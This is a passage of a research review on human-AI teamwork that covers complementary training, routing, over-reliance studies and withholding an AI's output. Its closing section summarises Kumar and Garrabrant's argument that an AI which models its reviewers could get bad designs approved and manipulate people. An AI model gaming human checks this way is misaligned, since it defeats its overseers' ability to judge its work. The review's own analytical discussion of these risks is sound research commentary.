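The argument does hold in an artificial example built for it, where a linear model lost 16.5 points of accuracy but actual utility rose from 0.593 to 0.654. In simplified versions of the real data with two features each, an exhaustive search for the highest actual utility brought gains of less than 0.01 on two datasets and losses on the other two. A less accurate model can therefore be the better teammate, but these experiments give little reason to expect it in practice.

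*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger theoretical case for training a model differently. In its model, a person and an AI each hold pieces of evidence, and the person already knows some of the AI's evidence. Suppose each is right 80% of the time alone and the person weighs both sources equally. By the paper's formulas, the pair is right 83.4% of the time if the person already knows half of the AI's evidence, and 87.2% if the person knows a tenth of it. Training the AI to supply evidence the person lacks can therefore make the pair more accurate, even if the AI alone is no more accurate than before.

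The pair may still not beat the AI alone. Kong and colleagues also analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. Help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o, the stronger model, would have done better alone. This was partly because people gave its advice only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

### Contradicting people where they feel sure

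A model trained for the cases people get wrong may also lose their trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people judge an AI largely by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. A model that has given up accuracy on those cases will often disagree with them there, and they may then ignore it on the hard cases it was built for.

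Amin and colleagues turn this into a rule. When people are confident, they keep their own answer. When they are unsure, they accept the model's answer with probability r, which is 1 minus the share of confident cases in which the model disagrees with them. With two possible answers and unrelated errors, the rate of disagreement is:

disagreement = a·e + (1 − a)·(1 − e)

Here a is the person's accuracy on the confident cases and e is the model's error rate on them. If the person is right on 90% of these cases, even a perfect model disagrees with them on the other 10%, so under this rule a model can lose trust by correctly disagreeing.

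In a made-up example, a person feels sure about 60 of 100 cases and gets 57 of them right. On the other 40, the person is right half the time.

| Model | Disagreement on confident cases | Model's accuracy on unsure cases | Right answers by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 65% | 82.4 |
| Specialist in the person's weak spots | 70% | 85% | 81.2 |
| Specialist in agreeing with the person | 5% | 55% | 78.9 |
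| Switching between the two specialists | 5% | 85% | 90.3 |

The specialist in weak spots is much better than the standard model on the 40 unsure cases, but the person accepts its advice in only 30% of them. Amin and colleagues remove this conflict by switching between two specialists. They train one to agree with people on cases where people tend to be confident, and the other to be right on the rest. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever specialist is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence.

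They also derive a minimum for how much this reduces the average error measure compared with the best single model:

gain ≥ (2a − 1)·μ·p(1 − p)·D²/2

The share of confident cases is p, D is the distance between the two specialists' weights, and μ describes how sharply the error rises as a model's weights move away from their best values. The guaranteed gain is largest when confident and unsure cases are equally common and the specialists' weights are far apart. It is zero if the person's confident answers are no better than guesses (a = 0.5).

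A test on real images used WoofNette, a set of photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. The person alone was right 65.1% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Specialist in agreement | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Specialist in weak spots | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
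| Switching between specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Each specialist was less accurate than the standard model, but switching between them raised the team's accuracy from 69.1% to 75.1%. Amin and colleagues describe this gain of 6 percentage points as an improvement of up to 9%, which is a relative figure.

However, the switching system was right 82.6% of the time without the person, so including the person lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The comparison also favours switching because the switching system uses two networks, each as large as the single standard one. Amin and colleagues had stopped training early to leave room for a human contribution, so the standard network was far less accurate than it could have been. Switching between two standard networks of the same size would have been a fairer comparison.

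The model specialized in people's weak spots is better evidence for deliberately limiting a model. It was right only 61.0% of the time, but with the person it reached 70.0%, more than either achieved alone. However, the standard model reached 69.9% without a person, and the single model trained for the team reached 70.9%.

All the team results depend on the rule for reliance. Amin and colleagues modelled people from 4,644 labels that annotators gave to 500 images, using annotator agreement as a stand-in for confidence. They simulated the final decisions, so nobody saw the system's advice and decided whether to follow it. Earlier behavioural studies support the idea that disagreement reduces trust, but not necessarily at the rate the rule assumes.

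The remedy is also questionable. The agreement specialist learns from people's answers, including their mistakes, so people trust it partly because it repeats their errors. This does no direct harm if confident people never change their minds, as the rule assumes, but in practice they sometimes do, and a system that confirms a confident mistake removes a chance to correct it.

### Hypotheses that researchers would miss

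A program that suggests ideas can complement people by avoiding the ideas they would have anyway. The information scientist Don Swanson provided an early example. Some papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulatory condition, to thick blood, and others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Because nobody worked in both fields, Swanson was the first to propose fish oil as a treatment, and experiments later supported him.

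Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, automated this search. Their program looks for materials that might have a useful property, such as turning heat into electricity. It estimates how plausible each material is from the wording of published papers. It also measures the distance between the material and the property in a network of papers, authors and topics, where a long distance means that few researchers know about both. A setting between −1 and 1 controls how the two scores are combined. Negative values favour materials close to current researchers, positive values favour distant ones, and 0 ranks materials by plausibility alone.

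For most properties, people took longer to discover the program's suggestions as the setting rose. Most of the distant suggestions were still undiscovered, so Sourati and Evans judged their merit with physical calculations and data on protein interactions, which were available for about 45% of the properties. Average merit did not fall much until the setting reached about 0.4, and the best balance was usually between 0.2 and 0.3. These scores are simulated, and laboratory tests might give different results.

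Their measure of what researchers are likely to think of seems sound. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) used it in the opposite direction, to predict which drugs and vaccines researchers would try against COVID-19. Within a year, 36 to 38% of the predicted treatments had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% for a method that used only the content of papers.

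Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, applied the idea to research on language models. Distance in a network was not useful there, because researchers work across so many topics that almost every pair of ideas is at most two steps apart. They broke 16,068 papers down into 273 recurring ideas, then trained one model to judge whether three ideas fit together and another to judge whether any existing group of authors was likely to combine them. The resulting proposals were more varied than those of two leading language models. On average, people rated them about as highly as those of the best competitor.

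They also built a version using only data from before 2025 and checked it against papers from 2025. When it selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, those combinations appeared in the 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, favouring unlikely ideas raised the rate to 3.24 times chance. This test can only count ideas that people eventually had, so it provides little evidence about the most distant ones.

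Both programs can still find the obvious ideas but rank them lower, so the limit is easy to adjust or reverse. At its extreme settings, though, Sourati and Evans's program ignores plausibility and may propose nonsense.

### Chess partners for a weaker player

A strong partner can also be unhelpful if a weaker one can't follow its plans. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), using Leela, a chess program that plays better than any person, and Maia, a program that imitates human players. Their version of Maia plays like someone in roughly the bottom fifth of players on an online chess site.

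In one of the two games, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong partner or Maia, the weak one, plays it. A brilliant move is useless if Maia plays the next one and can't follow it up. In the other game, the strong partner chooses the type of piece and Maia chooses a move with a piece of that type.

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner. One uses Maia to guide its search, another calculates the likely results of each move given who might play next, and the third is Leela with further training on team games. Teams led by each of the three beat teams led by Leela in both games. The best team in the coin-toss game took 66.5% of the points, counting a draw as half a win. In ordinary chess, its strong partner took only 14% of the points against Leela.

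In the coin-toss game, the best partner's advantage over Leela came from Maia's moves. The partner's own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Maia's moves lost an average of 3.37 points on the partner's team and 4.21 on Leela's. The partner therefore gave up 0.21 points per move on its own moves and gained 0.84 on Maia's. Some of the gain came from setting traps for the other team's weak player, which has no equivalent in work without an opponent.

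Weakness alone did not help, since a team with Maia in both roles lost to Leela's team. The partners did well because they anticipated what Maia would do next. Hamade and colleagues tested them with Maia, a program that imitates people, so it is still unknown whether a real beginner would benefit as much.

### Two systems in medicine

Medical systems usually limit what the AI decides rather than what it learns. CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is a router added to an existing diagnostic model. It uses past cases to learn the confidence scores at which the model was more reliable than clinicians, and it leaves cases with other scores to the clinicians. On past British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration and missed no more cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians'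 workload by 66%.

CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, so its results support careful deferral but are not evidence for or against training a model to be weaker. The results also come from past cases, so they don't show how clinicians would perform if they received only the deferred scans. Clinicians might do worse on those scans, as the people in Pesenti and colleagues' experiment did.

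The Swedish mammography trial tested AI in a restricted role during actual screening, with about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, the AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most scans, two read those with the highest risk, and the radiologists decided whom to call back. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had reduced the reading workload by 44%.

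The trial is far stronger evidence that radiologists and an AI can work well together than any of the simulations. It does not show that restricting the AI's role caused the benefit, because no group in the trial had an AI with a larger role. It also did not compare a standard model with one trained to specialise in what radiologists miss.

### An assistant for one person

Joint training could produce the personal assistant that Terziyan and Kaikova imagined, with the person's own answers as h. But the experiments mostly used pooled answers or a model of a typical person. Wilder and colleagues used answers from many volunteers and a panel of pathologists, Mozannar and Sontag imitated an average annotator, and Amin and colleagues estimated typical confusions from a group. A model trained to complement an average person may be less accurate on the cases where an unusual user most needs help.

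Fitting a model to one person takes a lot of data. An engineer needs roughly 60 of the person's answers to estimate an error rate of about 20% to within 10 percentage points. Ten kinds of case require about 600 answers, all to questions with known right answers, and the person's abilities may change while the engineer collects them. Mozannar and Sontag reduced the need for labels by training a second model to predict when the expert would be wrong, but they still used the annotators' answers for 5,000 images.

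One way round the problem is to learn from many people and then adapt to a new one, as *L2CU* (2026) aims to do. Another, used in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023), is to train a model and router on records of ordinary decisions and their results, such as the interest rates that a lender offered and the profits that followed. One version learns the strengths of each decision-maker and sends each case to the person or model likely to do best. The records don't show what would have happened at a different interest rate, so the method has to estimate it. It also assigns cases among several people rather than helping one person with every case.

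None of these experiments tested an assistant with disabled people, many of whom may have no use for a deliberately weakened model. A blind person who needs descriptions of images wants the most accurate ones. Training a model for one person's gaps makes more sense when capacity is limited, as in a small model that has to run on a hearing aid. A hearing-aid trial could compare three models of the same size: one trained in the ordinary way, one fitted to an average user and one fitted to the wearer.

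## How people respond to stronger and weaker assistants

Most of the training experiments described so far used stored answers or simulated users, so the person's behaviour couldn't change with the quality of the advice. Real people may work harder alongside a weak assistant and stop checking a strong one. If that effect is large enough, making a model less accurate could improve the final decisions.

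### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this idea in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. His explanation uses a model in which a recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or check the application. Checking takes effort C and always reveals the right answer. A right decision is worth 1, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the recommendation is wrong is greater than C.

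Suppose C is 0.2. If a recommendation is 70% likely to be right, accepting it is worth 0.7 and checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the recruiter checks and always decides correctly. If it is 90% likely to be right, accepting is worth 0.9, so the recruiter stops checking and decides correctly only 90% of the time, which means the better AI has led to worse decisions. The recruiter is still better off, because the saved effort is worth more than the lost accuracy, but the employer isn't.

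The assumption that checking always works is too optimistic, since recruiters without AI in the experiment were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua writes that the same conflict would arise if effort improved accuracy without guaranteeing a correct answer. But if a recruiter's own checks are less reliable than the AI, staying alert may add little.

Each recruiter spent about an hour on 44 applications for a software engineering job, deciding whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills, so he could score every decision. He randomly assigned recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Everyone judged four applications alone and eight with their assigned help, and got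 feedback on each. The main results come from the last 32 applications, judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

The table's figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect. The score from 1 to 10 also depends on the recruiters' confidence, so a confident error lowers it more than a hesitant one.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
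|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The weaker of the two imperfect AIs clearly made recruiters slower, but there is much less evidence that it made them more accurate. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference on the score that includes confidence was borderline, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.05 depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controlled for.

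The recruiters with the 85% AI don't seem to have stopped paying attention, since they spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer, and it isn't clear what they did with the extra time. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and the number of clicks did not differ clearly between the two groups. Those with the 75% AI may have read more closely, or spent longer deciding whether to believe the recommendation.

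Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have done far better by accepting everything it recommended. They overruled it too often, which is nearly the opposite of blind trust. The table shows that they departed from the AI on about 26 of every 100 applications. To finish at 74.4%, they must have corrected about 8 of its errors and spoiled about 18 of its right answers.

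The same arithmetic gives an odd result for the 75% AI. Recruiters disagreed with it on about 47 of every 100 applications, which implies that they corrected about 24 errors and changed about 23 right answers to wrong ones. But an AI with 75% accuracy makes only 25 errors per 100, and people who were right 72% of the time unaided seem unlikely to have caught nearly all of them. This AI may have been less accurate on the last 32 applications than it was overall, in which case the recruiters improved on it by more than the headline figures suggest.

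The weaker AI seems to have helped mainly experienced recruiters. It raised their score by 0.29, compared with 0.06 for the 85% AI. Among less experienced recruiters, the figures were 0.12 and 0.07, but these estimates are much less certain. Dell'Acqua also writes that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, yet their advantage over recruiters without AI was about 0.30 in both halves of the main task.

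Collins also sees a problem with how the AIs were described. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had been performing "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the accuracy figures might have changed how recruiters behaved. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. If a less flattering description is enough to keep people alert, an employer could use one with the better AI.

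The study is still a working paper, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a look back at the institute's earlier research, cites the 2022 version and calls the results "clear and striking". That description is too strong for a borderline difference on one of two measures.

Stronger evidence that a capable adviser can do harm comes from a setting where the advice is often wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe work by Khan and colleagues (2024), who had language models of different strengths each argue for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models and were less accurate as a result. The stronger models were more persuasive but no more often right, so the finding is a reason to limit persuasion but provides little evidence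 about limiting accuracy.

People also differ in how readily they accept advice, so no single level of accuracy would keep everyone attentive. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants who trusted technology more accepted more of an assistant's faulty suggestions, while those who enjoy deep thinking rejected more.

### Errors that follow a simple rule

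A limited model might also help people by failing in ways they can anticipate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019). In their game, people on an assembly line decide whether objects are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A player who accepts Marvin's answer gains 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. The player can instead press a button that computes the right answer, but doing so earns nothing.

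With these payments, accepting an answer pays only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects. A player who accepts every answer gains 80 × 4 = 320 cents and loses 20 × 16 = 320 cents, and so makes no net gain. A player who knows which 20 objects Marvin gets wrong can compute those and keep the 320 cents. Marvin is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from knowing where it fails.

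Bansal and colleagues generated the rule for defective objects at random, so players couldn't learn to do the task themselves. All they could learn from the feedback after each object was when to trust Marvin. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out after about 45 rounds that colour didn't matter.

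Players earned more when a single combination of features described Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues also report that people learned better when the rule had no exceptions. If Marvin fails on only 90% of small circles, an occasional success can make a correct rule look wrong.

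The experiment had 25 players in each condition, and the researchers discarded the quarter with the lowest scores to remove careless workers. This probably also removed some people who tried and failed to find the rule, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than the results suggest. There is little other evidence. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few researchers have compared the effects of different patterns of AI errors.

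These results support a deliberate limit only if it creates a simple boundary that the user can see, such as a lack of training on X-rays of children. Removing a tenth of a network's connections doesn't create one, because the resulting errors could appear anywhere. The engineer can also tell people about a planned limit, so they don't have to learn it through mistakes as the players did. For models whose weak spots nobody planned, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recommends showing people, as they work, which subjects the AI has succeeded and failed in.

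The boundary between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong also has to stay stable across updates. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when engineers replace a model that people have learned to use. A new version can be more accurate overall and still make errors on cases where users had come to trust the old one.

Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy in the game from 80 to 88 objects out of 100, but Marvin now fails on 5 of the 80 it used to get right. An experienced player keeps accepting Marvin's answers on those 80 and computing the rest. The player gains 4 cents for each of the 75 correct answers and loses 16 cents for each of the 5 wrong ones, so the total drops from 320 to 220 cents. The player earns nothing from Marvin's improvement on the other 20 objects until they notice it.

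On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training did not produce updates compatible with users' earlier experience. They propose adding a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Engineers can set the size of the penalty to choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. This is a mild deliberate limit with a clearer purpose than making a model worse throughout. But it preserves users' habits, and in the long run it may be better to explain the change and let users relearn.

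### The average result of working with an AI

The recruiters with the 85% AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, which is common. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experimental studies published between 2020 and 2023. They compared people working with an AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23).

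Results varied widely around the average, and Recchia and colleagues summarise the main differences. Human-AI combinations lost accuracy when people made decisions but gained when they created content. They usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but when people were stronger, the combination beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have learned to design better combinations by then, or there may have been too few studies to show a clear effect.

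The gains where people were stronger than the AI do not by themselves justify using a weaker AI, because a weaker AI also sets a lower standard to beat. The studies also covered different tasks, and people may be better at judging an AI's advice on the tasks where they outperform it.

Disappointing results also appear outside the years the meta-analysis covers. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025), an interview from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes similar outcomes when researchers gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

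A much weaker human partner does help in some cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people who could answer only slightly more than a third of the questions alone worked in teams with AIs, and the teams got 81.7% right. Choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have got only about three quarters right, so some of the teams' correct answers must have been ones that none of their AIs had given. The people rarely overruled the AIs outright, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses.

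Earlier successes may owe less to people's good judgement than they seemed to. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked through difficult questions with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest a simpler explanation for the original result, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

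### Two large tests with language models

Two studies from 2026 measured how much people could add to a language model and how much they added in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, to 1,886 questions about general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Shi, Christ and colleagues, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which an AI might be lying. Its main comparison was with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models.

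The table gives the main results. In both studies, the human answer is the most common answer from several people. Xu and colleagues left out one set of questions that were too easy for the model, and reported accuracy on 952 test questions.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right where the AI was wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
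| Ceiling | About 78% | 78.0% |
| Routing, compared with the better partner alone | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't show whether routing helped, but it does show that any benefit was small compared with the nine points available.

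The failure in the other study is more informative, because people and the AI were almost equally accurate. Only one of them was right on 28.2% of items, including 15.5% where it was the AI. A router therefore had to choose correctly in only about 55% of those cases to beat the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which overstates the rules' performance, average accuracy was slightly below that of the better partner.

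Routing failed because confidence was a poor indicator of who was right. Xu and colleagues found that, on the questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. A router that sends questions out for help when the model's confidence is low will miss the errors the model makes with high confidence.

The high ceilings also depend on the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and excluded those on which a screening model scored 70% or more. People would have less to add on tasks that current models do nearly perfectly.

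Both teams then showed people some of the model's output. Xu and colleagues showed them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, but only the larger gain was statistically significant. The model got more questions wrong than right, so the questions it got wrong still accounted for about a third of the total improvement. The test had too few questions to rule out that seeing two candidate answers also helps people catch the model's errors.

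Shi and colleagues found a much worse pattern among raters who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. On the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On the items that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The two changes nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%.

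Most of the damage would therefore not show in an overall figure. People could correct Sonnet on 12.7% of items without help but on only about 7% with it. This lowered the highest accuracy possible from choosing between their answers and Sonnet's from 78% to about 72%. No router could recover the difference, because neither answer was right on those items. On one set of detailed plans for an AI agent, people who saw candidate answers recognised 81.2% of the unsafe plans, compared with 89.7% for people without help.

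Listing alternatives did little to prevent this. When the model's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of lie detection and 16% in a test of emotional understanding. They didn't know which answer the model ranked highest, so perhaps its explanation for that answer was more convincing.

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between kinds of assistance are observational. The groups of raters may have differed in ability or care, so the candidate answers may not have caused all of the fall in accuracy. Some tests also put the assistance at a disadvantage. Accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers on one set of factual questions, but those answers came from a version of the model that couldn't search the web. Accuracy fell similarly with a different method and model,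 from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Google's Gemini got wrong. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the unmatched groups remain a problem.

In that other method, the AI divided each task into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. On a test of cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. A related method that Xu and colleagues tried did not improve the detection of deception. The model had divided the conversations into questions about their topics, such as gardening advice, and included none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

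### Showing evidence without a verdict

If people copy an AI's errors, one remedy is to withhold its answer without weakening the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by having people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person.

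The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Sending the low-confidence sentences to people worked here because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which it wasn't in the two later studies.

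Jain and colleagues then drew raters from the same pool and split them into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The AI was the same throughout, so any difference came from what the raters saw or from chance differences between the groups.

Raters did best when they saw evidence and search results without the AI's verdict. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 79.3% of the time where the hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. Where the hidden verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be chance.

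Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict alone hurt accuracy less than one with reasoning or a confidence score. Neither search results alone nor a pair of opposing arguments from the AI made a clear difference. The quotations seem to have been the useful part, since they save people the work of finding evidence and leave the judgement to them.

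In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, majority votes based on the evidence were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Jain and colleagues compare this with the 89.3% from unaided raters, but the unaided votes came from the study's first round, and some of the later raters had more experience. When unaided raters from the same pool tried again after more practice, the combined system reached 90.3%, so some of the two-point gain may be due to practice.

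With practice, unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set by the last round, and showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Help that suits a beginner can hinder someone who has learned the job, so an employer would have to keep testing whether it still helps.

Recchia and colleagues tried another way to reduce the influence of a single answer. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half the participants had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they could talk to it. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The method could still be worthwhile when human reviewers are there to catch the model's errors and missing one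 is much worse than a false alarm.

In their other experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online. These people already knew the model's answers, unlike the raters who benefited from evidence in Jain and colleagues' study, so it may matter a good deal whether people see the evidence before a verdict.

### Asking first and restricting the options

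A system can also delay its answer until the person has given one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this along with other measures that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction might well remove them.

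Asking people for their own answer first preserves a record that a router can use even if they later change their minds, but it doesn't guarantee a good final decision. In five of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, doctors who had first made their own diagnosis resolved fewer than 60% of disagreements correctly. The people in *AI, Take the Wheel* also began with their own guess. Even when they were highly confident, they kept their answer only 38.1% of the time, and they often revised it with content from the AIs.

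Another approach is to restrict the person's choices. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studied systems that give people a shortlist and require them to choose from it. The system uses past cases to set the length of each list so that the lists include the right answer at a known rate. A list might have one option for an easy case and five for a hard one.

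Suppose a person choosing freely is right 75% of the time. If the AI limits the choice to a list that contains the right answer in 95% of cases, and the person picks it in 85% of those, the person is right about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.85). The restriction helps as long as the person picks correctly from more than 79% (75/95) of the lists that contain the right answer. The person never has to decide whether to trust the AI, which is where people go wrong in many of the other experiments.

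In a study with 2,751 participants, people who had to choose from the AI's list of answers did better than those who could also choose something else. The restriction also prevents people who know the right answer from giving it when it isn't on the list. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but it is a poor fit for human oversight of an AI, where the most valuable answer may be one that the AI has ruled out.

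The two 2026 studies may have found weaker results because their candidate lists differed from these shortlists. The lists had a fixed maximum length but no guaranteed rate of containing the right answer. They also included an explanation for each candidate, which could persuade people to accept a wrong one, whereas the shortlists narrowed the options without giving explanations.

### Withholding output or lowering ability

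On present evidence, withholding some of a strong model's output is more likely to help than making the model weaker. In the recruitment experiment, when the AI was ten points less accurate, people spent ten more seconds on each application but did not reliably make more correct decisions. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the AI's verdict and reasoning produced a measurable gain without making the AI less capable. Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment also supports this conclusion, since people did equally well with a 55% and a 66% accurate assistant once the confidence scores were equally informative.

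Withholding output also has the advantage that a system can do it selectively. Jain and colleagues hid the AI's verdicts only on the sentences where it was uncertain. They used its verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences, where it was right about 92% of the time. A weaker model would probably have made more errors on those sentences too, and no person would have caught them. If users improve or the task changes, an engineer can also make the hidden verdicts visible again in an afternoon, whereas restoring an ability may require retraining the model.

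The advantage is less certain than this comparison suggests, because the evidence comes largely from one fact-checking task and from raters with little practice, and no experiment has compared the two approaches directly. A fair test would give people either a strong or a weak model and show them either its evidence alone or its evidence with a verdict. All four groups would read the same description of the AI apart from its accuracy, which would avoid the problem that Collins found. The researchers should report how often people corrected the model's errors, how often they changed its right answers to wrong ones, and how the strong model would have scored alone. The test should also run for weeks, because the extra attention that a weak AI seems to produce and the benefit of evidence may both fade as people get used to the work.

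## Leaving knowledge out of a model

A strong model's hidden output is easy to restore, which is a weakness when the aim is to prevent harm. The knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who gets past the restriction can use it. The problem is worst with open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their trained weights. It may be safer to keep a model from ever learning a dangerous subject.

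### Early arguments for ignorance

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for caution about advanced AI that models people's preferences, approval or behaviour. Their main reason was that such a model makes the AI's work harder to check. Suppose that half of an AI's designs for a city's transit system are good, and that expert reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned what reviewers like and gets 60% of its bad designs approved, only 60% of the approved designs are good. (The numbers are invented, but the transit system is their example.)

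They also worried that a programming error could reverse an AI's goal, which would likely do more harm if the goal refers to human preferences than if it is something abstract, such as solving puzzles. An AI that accurately understands human psychology is also better able to manipulate people.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider these arguments decisive. An AI with no model of what people want is hard to put to good use, because someone has to specify each task completely. Even a puzzle contains some information about its designer.

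Their caution conflicts with the idea of a complementary assistant, which has to learn where a person's judgement falls short. In doing so, it also learns where that person is easiest to mislead.

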